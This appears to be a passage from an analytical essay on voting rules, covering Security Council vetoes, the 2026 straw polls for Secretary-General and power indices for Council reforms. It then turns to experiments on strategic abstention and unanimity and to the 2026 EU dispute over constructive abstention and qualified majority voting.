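A resolution extending UN reporting on Houthi attacks in the Red Sea had more votes to spare. It passed with 13 in favour and none against, and China and Russia again abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Extends Secretary-General’s Reporting Mandate on Houthi Attacks in Red Sea*, 2026). No elected member was decisive this time, but each permanent member still was.

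Under Article 27(3) as written, both resolutions would have failed. With a weight of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each elected member, supporters of the South Sudan resolution had a total weight of 27 and supporters of the Red Sea resolution had 31, against a quota of 39.

China and Russia voted the same way on both resolutions and on the 2025 text on Western Sahara. The 4% figure doesn't reflect this alignment or the negotiations before a vote, in which sponsors can change a text until nobody wants to veto it.

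### Choosing a Secretary-General

The Council also uses a vote with three possible answers and a veto to recommend a Secretary-General, whom the General Assembly then appoints under Article 97 of the Charter. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Council held ten straw polls on his successor between 30 July and 30 November.

Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that each member marks a ballot for every candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". To win the recommendation, a candidate needs at least nine encouragements and no discouragement from a permanent member. An elected member's "no opinion" therefore has the same effect as "discouraged", because neither counts toward the nine, while a permanent member's "discouraged" blocks the candidate and its "no opinion" does not.

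The polls differ from votes on resolutions in other ways. Members can encourage several candidates at once. The ballot is secret, and the figures come from leaks because the Council does not publish the results. A discouraging vote is not binding, so a permanent member can use one to bargain over a candidate it might eventually accept.

In the sixth poll, on 16 October, the permanent members used red ballots for the first time. ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reports that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with nine encouragements, but that she and her two closest rivals each received two discouragements on red ballots. The Council went back to identical ballots for the seventh poll, held after Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates entered the race. Grynspan received 11 encouragements and four discouragements in that poll.

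That total does not show whether she could win. If every set of four members were equally likely to be the opponents, the chance that none of them was permanent would be 210/1,365, or about 15%. The red ballots show whether any opponent is a permanent member, but they also make it clearer to a candidate where the opposition lies.

Grynspan's support rose to 12 on 5 November and fell to ten in the ninth poll. Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) reports that at least two permanent members opposed every candidate in that poll. In the tenth poll, she had 11 encouragements and four discouragements, two of them from permanent members, according to People's Daily Online's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). She had reached the threshold of nine in each of these polls, and more support from elected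 members could not help her.

Banjo (2026), in *Only 1 Permanent Member Voted Against UAE's Candidate*, reports that a single permanent member opposed Nusseibeh in the tenth poll. She had only eight encouragements, one fewer than she needed, and that permanent member could still veto her.

Nakamura's theorem implies that a contest with veto players can end in deadlock but not in a cycle where every option loses to another. If every candidate has an opponent among the permanent members, recommending nobody is the unbeaten option. That option becomes less attractive as the end of Guterres's term approaches, so the permanent members have a reason to compromise, although each may prefer to wait for another to do so first.

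### A debate after every veto

Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto in the Council. On 17 September 2026 China and Russia vetoed a US draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran. Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* that the draft received 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. The Assembly met because of the veto on 1 October, the tenth working day after the vote.

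Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the debate. China's representative defended the veto and blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement. The European Union's representative argued that no state should prevent the Council from functioning. The Assembly's president then had to send the Council a summary. The Assembly cannot override a veto.

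The debate does not change which coalitions win, but a permanent member that vetoes a draft must now expect a public discussion of its reasons. This could push a nearly indifferent member towards abstaining, which does not trigger a debate. It also gives a permanent member a reason to look for allies before the vote. If seven of the 15 members withhold their support, the draft fails without a veto and no debate follows, as happened to the Russian draft on Western Sahara.

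Any such effect has been too weak to stop vetoes on issues that matter greatly to a permanent member. Russia vetoed the draft on Western Sahara only 29 days after the debate on Iran.

### More members, or two vetoes to block

Proposals to reform the Council usually add members or weaken the veto. Abe compares them with a single number for the concentration of power, which is the sum of the squares of all members' Deegan–Packel indices. Economists use the same formula with market shares to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry. If a resolution needs k₁ of n₁ permanent members and k₂ of n₂ elected ones, the concentration is

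(k₁²/n₁ + k₂²/n₂) / (k₁ + k₂)².

For the rule as written, which requires all five permanent members and four of the ten elected members, this gives 0.0815. The lowest possible value with 15 members is 1/15, or 0.0667, when all have equal power. The table applies the formula to several reforms. It also gives the chance that a resolution passes if every member decides between yes and no by coin toss, which Abe's number does not measure. Neither column accounts for abstention.

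| Votes needed | Concentration | Resolution passes | Can one permanent member block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 permanent, 4 of 10 elected | 0.0815 | 2.6% | yes |
| 4 of 5 permanent, 4 of 10 elected | 0.0750 | 15.5% | no |
| 5 of 5 permanent, 4 of 14 elected | 0.0758 | 3.0% | yes |
| 5 of 6 permanent, 4 of 10 elected | 0.0712 | 9.1% | no |
| 6 of 6 permanent, 4 of 10 elected | 0.0760 | 1.3% | yes |
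| 5 of 11 permanent, 4 of 14 elected | 0.0422 | 70% | no |
| 11 of 11 permanent, 4 of 14 elected | 0.0540 | 0.05% | yes |

Abe finds that adding a sixth permanent member reduces concentration more than letting four of the five permanent members decide. But in that calculation a resolution still needs only five permanent votes, so the change both adds a member and abolishes the individual veto. If the sixth member also had a veto, concentration would fall only to 0.0760 and the Council would pass half as many resolutions. If it had a veto and the required total stayed at nine votes, only three elected members would be needed and concentration would rise to 0.0852.

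The same difficulty affects the largest reform in the table. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Council with 11 permanent and 14 elected members. With the present thresholds, concentration would fall by about half, to 0.0422, but nine of 25 votes could pass a resolution, so the game would be improper. If all 11 permanent members had a veto, the chance of passing a resolution would fall to about one in 2,100, although concentration would still be lower than it is now. Abe accepts that the ease of passing proposals needs a separate measure.

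The values are also low in large part because they are based on the Deegan–Packel index. A concentration of 0.0815 is equivalent to about 12 equally powerful members. Summing the squared Shapley–Shubik indices instead gives 0.193, equivalent to about five equal members, which is closer to how critics of the veto see the Council. Abe rejects this alternative because it fails one of the measure's four axioms, which gives a formula for averaging the concentration of overlapping minimal winning coalitions. That axiom is a technical choice that critics of the veto have no strong reason to accept.

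Enlargement alone has done little for elected members in the past. In 1965 the Council gained four elected seats, which let more countries serve, and the threshold rose from seven votes to nine. Under the rule as practised, with permanent members abstaining a third of the time, an elected member's influence on the Penrose measure fell from 0.027 to 0.024, while a permanent member's rose from 0.074 to 0.078.

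Gould and Rablen (2014), in *Equitable Representation in Councils*, argue that reformers should pay more attention to how countries take turns on the Council. They ask whether citizens everywhere are equally likely to see the Council reach the decision they prefer, treating abstention as a third voting option. By this standard, the permanent members are over-represented because they never leave the Council. They do not have too much power on it, and some have too little. Gould and Rablen find little support for abolishing the veto, but under their criteria no country would have both a veto and a permanent seat.

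Requiring two vetoes to block a resolution would change the Council more than adding elected seats would. A resolution with at least nine yes votes would fail only if two or more permanent members voted no. All 9,949 current ways of passing a resolution would remain, and there would be 5 × 3,473 = 17,365 more in which exactly one permanent member votes no. The Council's power to act would rise from 4.0% to 11.0%.

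An elected member's Penrose measure would triple, from 0.024 to 0.076, and a permanent member's would nearly double, from 0.078 to 0.151. Permanent members gain on this measure because a veto by one of them would no longer make the votes of the other four irrelevant. But each could no longer be certain of stopping a resolution alone. A government that values the veto as protection against decisions aimed at itself or its allies would not see the higher measure as compensation. Any of the five could also block the amendment, because all of them would have to ratify it.

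Applied to the votes of 2025 and 2026, the reform would have changed one result in six:

| Vote | In favour | Vetoes or permanent members against | Literal text | Practice | Two vetoes to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Sahara, 2025 | 11 | 0 | fails | passes | passes |
| South Sudan | 9 | 0 | fails | passes | passes |
| Red Sea | 13 | 0 | fails | passes | passes |
| Iran | 11 | 2 | fails | fails | fails |
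| Western Sahara, US draft | 11 | 1 | fails | fails | passes |
| Western Sahara, Russian draft | 3 | 1 | fails | fails | fails |

The reform would not have settled the tenth straw poll either, because two permanent members opposed Grynspan and Nusseibeh had too few encouragements. Even the one result that changes is uncertain, because China abstained on the US draft when Russia's veto was enough to defeat it. China might have voted no as well if two vetoes had been needed.

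## Unanimity, veto and abstention when voters hold different information, 1996 to 2026

Members of a group often want the same outcome but vote differently because they know different things. Jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and company directors want to approve only investments that will pay off. In such cases, the voting rule affects how well the group uses what its members know. The power calculations for the Security Council leave this out because they treat every vote as a statement of what a member wants.

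### Why an uninformed voter may abstain

In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Almost a million people already at the polls left the amendment blank, even though it came first on the ballot. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) explained how abstaining could be rational even if voting takes no time, effort or money.

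Suppose three committee members decide by a majority of votes cast and break ties by coin toss. All three want to adopt a reform if it is cheap and reject it if it is expensive. Member 1 knows the cost. Members 2 and 3 know only that the reform is expensive with probability 0.9, so either would reject it if deciding alone.

| Members 2 and 3 | If expensive (90%) | If cheap (10%) | Right decision overall |
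|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | rejected, right | rejected 2 to 1, wrong | 90% |
| One votes no, one abstains | rejected, right | tie, right half the time | 95% |
| Both abstain | rejected, right | adopted, right | 100% |

If the reform is expensive, member 1 votes no and the reform fails whatever member 2 does. So a no vote from member 2 changes the result only if the reform is cheap. Member 2's hunch is right nine times out of ten, but member 2's vote matters only when the hunch is wrong.

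Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this problem the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder for an oil lease wins because everyone else thought it was worth less, and so has probably paid too much. Bidders and voters should both consider what must be true if their bid wins or their vote decides the outcome.

Abstaining is less attractive if there may be no informed voter to rely on. Suppose there are n voters, and each is informed with probability p. An uninformed voter thinks one side is right with probability π, which is more than ½, and expects the other uninformed voters to abstain. That voter's choice matters in two cases:

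- If nobody is informed, voting replaces a coin toss and raises the chance of a right decision by π − ½.
- If exactly one other voter is informed and disagrees, which has probability 1 − π, voting turns a right decision into a coin toss.

Weighting each case by its probability, voting is better than abstaining only if

(1 − p)(π − ½) > (n − 1)p(1 − π)/2.

If a quarter of voters are informed on average, an uninformed voter in a group of three should vote only if they are more than 62.5% sure. In a group of seven, the threshold rises to 75% because somebody else is more likely to know the answer.

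The advice changes again if some voters support one side whatever the facts. Suppose two such partisans, who always vote no, join the committee of three. If members 2 and 3 still abstain, the reform always fails. If they both vote yes, they cancel the partisans' votes and leave the decision to member 1, so the reform passes 3 to 2 when it is cheap and fails 3 to 2 when it is expensive. The committee is then always right, although members 2 and 3 have voted for a reform that they think is probably too expensive.

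### Testing the swing voter's curse

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested these predictions on 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. A die roll chose one of two jars for each group. Both jars held six white balls, but jar 1 also held two red balls and jar 2 two yellow balls. Each student saw one ball, so on average a quarter of them learned which jar it was and the rest learned nothing. They could then vote for either jar or abstain. Every member earned 80 cents if the majority was right and five cents if it was wrong, whether or not they had voted.

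In some rounds, a computer added two or four votes for jar 1 to simulate partisans. The table shows what uninformed students should have done in theory and what they did.

| Chance of jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Vote for jar 2, predicted | Vote for jar 2, actual | Abstain, predicted | Abstain, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0% | 8% | 100% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 36% | 43% | 64% | 51% |
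| 1/2 | 4 | 76% | 77% | 24% | 19% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 100% | 73% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 67% | 63% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 73% | 58% | 27% | 38% |

The informed students voted for the right jar in all 422 cases. The uninformed ones changed their behaviour sharply as soon as the number of computer votes changed. That change is hard to reconcile with the economist John Matsusaka's simpler theory, in which people vote when they feel confident and otherwise abstain. The computer's votes did not make anyone more confident about the jar, so under that theory they should have had no effect.

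One result fits the simpler theory. When jar 1 was slightly more likely and the computer did not vote, 20% of uninformed students voted for jar 1, although its probability was 5/9, well below the 75% that would justify voting for it. The share was 30% in one of the two sessions and 10% in the other.

*Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* reports that most of the predictions also held in later experiments with larger electorates, but that adding partisans reduced the quality of decisions by significantly more than the theory predicts.

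### Unanimity and votes against one's own evidence

Requiring a jury to be unanimous is supposed to protect innocent defendants but let more guilty ones go free. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that it can produce many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

Suppose a committee of nine must agree unanimously to adopt a reform, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each member has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and they vote without talking to each other. If everyone followed their own evidence, the committee would adopt only about one in 50,000 bad reforms, but it would also reject 96% of good ones.

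Members who think about when their vote matters will not behave this way. A single no blocks the reform, so a member with unfavourable evidence changes the result only if the other eight all vote yes. If those eight are following their evidence, eight pieces of evidence are favourable and one is unfavourable. The odds that the reform is good are (7/3)⁷, or about 377 to 1, so this member should vote yes.

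But if every member with unfavourable evidence voted yes, the yes votes would carry no information and each member should go back to their own evidence. In equilibrium, members with unfavourable evidence therefore vote yes only some of the time. Let a be the probability that they do. Any member then votes yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3a if the reform is good and 0.3 + 0.7a if it is bad. A member with unfavourable evidence is willing to vote either way only if

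0.3(0.7 + 0.3a)⁸ = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7a)⁸, which gives a = 0.77.

So more than three-quarters of the votes from members with unfavourable evidence are yes votes. The same calculation for other sizes of committee gives these errors:

| Members | Unanimity adopts a bad reform | Unanimity rejects a good reform | Majority rule, either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% | 22% |
| 9 | 20% | 48% | 10% |
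| very many | 23% | 47% | almost 0% |

When a committee decides by majority rule, adding members brings in more evidence, and the chance of error falls toward zero as the committee grows. If the committee must be unanimous, each member gives less weight to their own doubts as it grows, and bad reforms become slightly more likely to pass.

This result depends on members voting once, without discussion, under a rule that lets a single no vote decide the outcome. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replaces these assumptions with more realistic ones. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree usually causes a mistrial. If acquittal must also be unanimous, a juror's vote matters when all the others want to acquit as well as when they all want to convict, so a juror whose vote matters can no longer infer that everyone else saw evidence of guilt. Under conditions the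 paper identifies, jurors then vote according to their own evidence, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

### Opposing without blocking

Under unanimity, a member with mild doubts must either hide them or block the reform. Under majority with veto, each member can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, so a member can express doubts without vetoing the reform. The reform passes if yes votes outnumber no votes and nobody vetoes it. The Security Council uses a close variant, though only its permanent members have a veto.

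Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) proved in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* that majority rules with a veto do at least as well as the usual unanimity rules, and often better. In the committee of nine, members can vote according to their evidence and leave the veto unused. An ordinary no vote then changes the result only if the other eight members are split four to four, when one more piece of evidence should decide the outcome. The committee errs 9.9% of the time, the same as under majority rule, compared with 34.0% under unanimity.

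If all members want the same outcome, the best voting plan under majority with veto is at least as good as the best one under unanimity, because members can reproduce any unanimity plan by never casting an ordinary no. The best plan under majority with veto is also an equilibrium, because if one member could make right decisions more likely by voting differently, there would be a better plan.

The argument does not guarantee that members will find the best plan. If nobody else ever casts an ordinary no, a single one cannot outvote eight yeses, so it has the same effect as a yes. Members then effectively choose between yes and veto, and the committee makes as many errors as under unanimity. But this equilibrium collapses as soon as some members with doubts start casting ordinary noes.

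The two rules are equally good in two other situations. In the first, all members already know which outcome they prefer, so they have nothing to learn from each other. Under either rule, a proposal then passes only if nobody objects strongly enough to block it.

In the second, one piece of unfavourable evidence is so strong that it should settle the matter, whatever the others have seen. Suppose that unfavourable evidence is r times as likely if the reform is bad as if it is good, and favourable evidence is g times as likely if the reform is good as if it is bad. One unfavourable piece outweighs favourable evidence from all the other members if

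r > gⁿ⁻¹.

A member who sees such evidence should block the reform, and both rules allow this. If the evidence is 70% accurate in both directions, r and g both equal 7/3, so the condition fails in any group of three or more.

### Majority with veto in the laboratory

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compared the rules in 48 sessions at the University of Bonn, each with 18 students. They played 50 rounds in groups of nine, which changed every round. A computer picked a blue or a red jar with equal probability and showed each student one ball from it. The group then voted, without talking, on which jar it was. Red was the status quo, so a veto meant the group chose red. Every member earned 100 points if the group's decision was right and 10 if it was wrong.

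In half of the sessions, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. In the other half, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30% of those in the red jar were red, so a red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar as from the blue one. A blue ball was only about 1.41 times as likely to come from the blue jar, and eight blue balls together were about 16 times as likely, so one red ball outweighed eight blue ones. In a group of 11, one red ball would not have outweighed ten blue ones, which together are 32 times as likely to come from the blue jar.

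There were six sessions for each rule in each setting. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds, after the students had gained some experience.

| Rule | 70% signals, predicted | 70% signals, actual | One red ball decides, predicted | One red ball decides, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 34.0 | 38.3 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Majority with veto | 9.9 | 12.7 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
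| The same, labelled constructive abstention | 9.9 | 36.3 | 6.3 | 15.7 |
| Majority | 9.9 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 29.3 |

When signals were 70% accurate, groups made three times as many mistakes under unanimity as under majority with veto. Majority with veto did about as well as majority rule. Under majority with veto, students with a red ball voted as the theory predicts, casting ordinary noes 94.5% of the time and vetoes only 2.3% of the time.

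Under unanimity, students who saw a red ball blocked 47% of the time, twice as often as predicted. 31% of students always blocked when they saw a red ball, and 41% always voted for blue. As a result, groups almost never chose blue wrongly, but they often failed to choose it when they should have. When Bouton and colleagues simulated group decisions from the students' actual behaviour, with five of the nine balls blue, unanimity gave the right answer only 4% of the time, compared with more than 30% in theory.

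In the second setting, majority rule did badly because the majority could outvote the one student who had seen a red ball. Groups made far fewer mistakes under the three versions with a veto, and the differences among those versions in the last 25 rounds were not statistically significant. Some errors are unavoidable even if everyone votes perfectly, because the blue jar produces at least one red ball in about 9% of groups and the red jar produces nine blue balls in 4%.

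Majority with veto was therefore close to the best rule in both settings, while unanimity failed in one and majority rule failed in the other. This matters when a committee writes its rules before knowing what kind of evidence its members will have.

### The same rule with another label

One set of groups played majority with veto under the same rules but with different button labels. Students chose among "blue", "abstain" and "red" instead of "blue", "red" and "veto". "Red" cast a veto, and "abstain" counted as an ordinary no. Bouton and colleagues called this version constructive abstention, after the EU procedure.

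With 70% signals, the new label almost tripled the error rate, from 12.7% to 36.3%, which was not significantly lower than under unanimity. Students who saw a red ball still cast an ordinary no 62% of the time, but their veto rate rose from 2% under the first label to 28%, perhaps because the veto button now matched the colour of their ball. Even students who saw a blue ball vetoed 5% of the time. If every student vetoed at the average rates, someone would block the blue jar in about two-thirds of the groups that should choose it, compared with about one in 11 under the first label.

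More careful voters cannot correct a mistaken veto, because no number of yes votes can overcome it. In the second setting, where students with a red ball ought to veto, the new label should have helped, but groups did no better with it.

In a column for the World Economic Forum (2015), the same economists had recommended unanimity with constructive abstention for its simplicity and reported strong experimental support for it. That support comes from the groups whose buttons were labelled "veto". The rule lost its entire advantage, in the setting where it was supposed to have one, when it was presented under the name the column recommended. Bouton and colleagues doubt that a label would mislead experienced voters such as EU ministers. This is plausible, but they tested only students. They advise committees with less experienced members to be careful about which option looks like the natural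 way to say no.

### Constructive abstention in the European Union

Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union requires unanimity for most decisions on foreign and security policy, but an abstention does not block a decision. A government that adds a formal declaration to its abstention does not have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union and must not act against it. The Treaty of Amsterdam introduced this option, called constructive abstention, in 1997.

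Under the article, a decision fails if the governments making such a declaration represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population. The nine smallest of the 27 states are a third of the members but have less than 5% of the population, so all nine could opt out and the decision would still stand. Germany, France and Italy could also opt out together without blocking it, because they are only three states, even though they have almost half the population.

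The EU's rule therefore differs from the one in the experiment, where ordinary noes defeated a proposal if they equalled or outnumbered the yes votes. In the EU, an abstention without a declaration does not count against a decision, while declared abstentions can defeat it well before they reach half. With a one-third limit, three declared abstentions would defeat a reform in the committee of nine. If members adjust their votes as in the 1998 theory, the committee errs 19% of the time under this limit, compared with 34% under unanimity and 9.9% under majority with veto.

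Governments have mostly used constructive abstention because of their own commitments. In 2008 Cyprus abstained so that the EU could send a mission to Kosovo, whose independence Cyprus does not recognise. In 2022 Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are militarily neutral, abstained on paying for weapons for Ukraine. These governments abstained to stay out without stopping the others, not because they lacked information or wanted to convey a private doubt.

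### The dispute of 2026

Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden want to explore moving from unanimity to qualified majority voting in foreign policy. In their letter of September 2026, they also ask governments to use constructive abstention more often.

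Of the two proposals, constructive abstention leaves every veto in place and helps only if the reluctant government chooses to use it, while qualified majority voting removes the veto. Under the usual version of qualified majority voting, a decision passes if 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) support it and they represent at least 65% of the population.

Smaller states object that this would let the large ones override them on sensitive matters such as sanctions or relations with a neighbour. They are right that this could happen, since the 12 smallest states could all vote no and still lose. Under unanimity, Malta can block a decision just as Germany can. Size does not fully explain which side a state takes, however, since Luxembourg is among the eleven.

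Article 31 allows majority votes in a few cases, such as carrying out a decision that governments have adopted unanimously, but a government can prevent such a vote by citing vital reasons of national policy. The leaders of the member states can extend majority voting to further cases, except those with military or defence implications, but they must agree unanimously, so any one of them can block the change. In theory, players may give up unanimity if each expects to win more often than it loses under majority rule, as in Gafni's example with three players. A government that expects to be outvoted on the issues it cares about most has no such reason.

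Recent Council votes give some idea of how often governments would be outvoted. Von Ondarza (2026), in *A year of Council votes*, counted 97 public votes between July 2025 and July 2026. Of these, 52 were unanimous, 19 had abstentions but no votes against, and 26 had at least one vote against. No government voted against in 73% of the votes, compared with up to 90% in some earlier years.

If all these votes had required unanimity, but abstentions had not blocked a proposal, 71 proposals would have passed and 26 would have failed. If abstentions had blocked too, only 52 would have passed. This comparison probably overstates how many proposals a veto would block, because a government may vote no when it knows its vote will not stop anything. The figures are also a poor guide to foreign policy, because von Ondarza does not separate it from other subjects.

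The small states did well under this system. Cyprus, Ireland, Lithuania and Luxembourg never abstained or voted no, while Germany did so seven times and Hungary 14 times. France did so twice, having done so only three times in more than 1,500 votes over the previous 15 years. Von Ondarza says the four small states negotiated well enough that they could accept the final compromises. This offers some reassurance to states that fear majority voting, although compromise might be harder on foreign policy than on a regulation that negotiators can adjust line by line.

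### When governments' interests conflict

The students in Bonn all earned the same amount from any given decision, but EU governments often disagree about what a good decision would be. The vetoes that the eleven governments call obstructive come mainly from such disagreements.

Bouton and colleagues find that majority with veto still does at least as well as unanimity even if a few members prefer the status quo for reasons of their own and will block a proposal whatever its merits. Such a member blocks the proposal under either rule, so the other members' votes matter only when no such member is present, and they can vote as though there were none.

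Majority with veto can improve decisions only on proposals that no government blocks for such a private reason. If each of 27 governments independently has a 1% chance of having one, about a quarter of proposals fail under either rule, and three-quarters fail if the chance is 5%.

Some governments may also support a proposal whatever the evidence, perhaps because it benefits them and burdens others. A government that doubts the proposal then has more reason to use its veto, because the supporters can outvote an ordinary no. The short argument for majority with veto does not cover this case, because it assumes that all members share one aim.

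Governments also negotiate at length before they vote, whereas the students could not talk to each other. In a 2011 experiment, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found that discussion before the vote greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule on decisions. Von Ondarza points out that the EU Council usually votes only after governments have largely agreed, and that none of its public votes ends in rejection. Much of the information may therefore come out during the talks. But a government with its own interests at stake can exaggerate its doubts to win concessions, and the threat of a veto makes the bluff more effective.

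Abstentions in the Council seldom resemble those in the Princeton experiment. Von Ondarza attributes Austria's 12 abstentions to disputes within its governing coalition. Bulgaria abstained eight times because of political crises at home. Similarly, German states abstain in the Bundesrat when their coalition partners disagree. Other members cannot safely read such an abstention as a sign that the government knows little or trusts better-informed members to decide.

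The experiment is most relevant to decisions where governments share a goal but are unsure how to reach it, such as whether a proposed sanction would work or whether a mission is safe enough to send. A government with doubts could then record them by abstaining, which would not block the others or require a treaty change. In the disputes behind the September letter, the government withholding consent usually knows what it wants, so the option to abstain instead of voting no will help only if that government does not mind losing.
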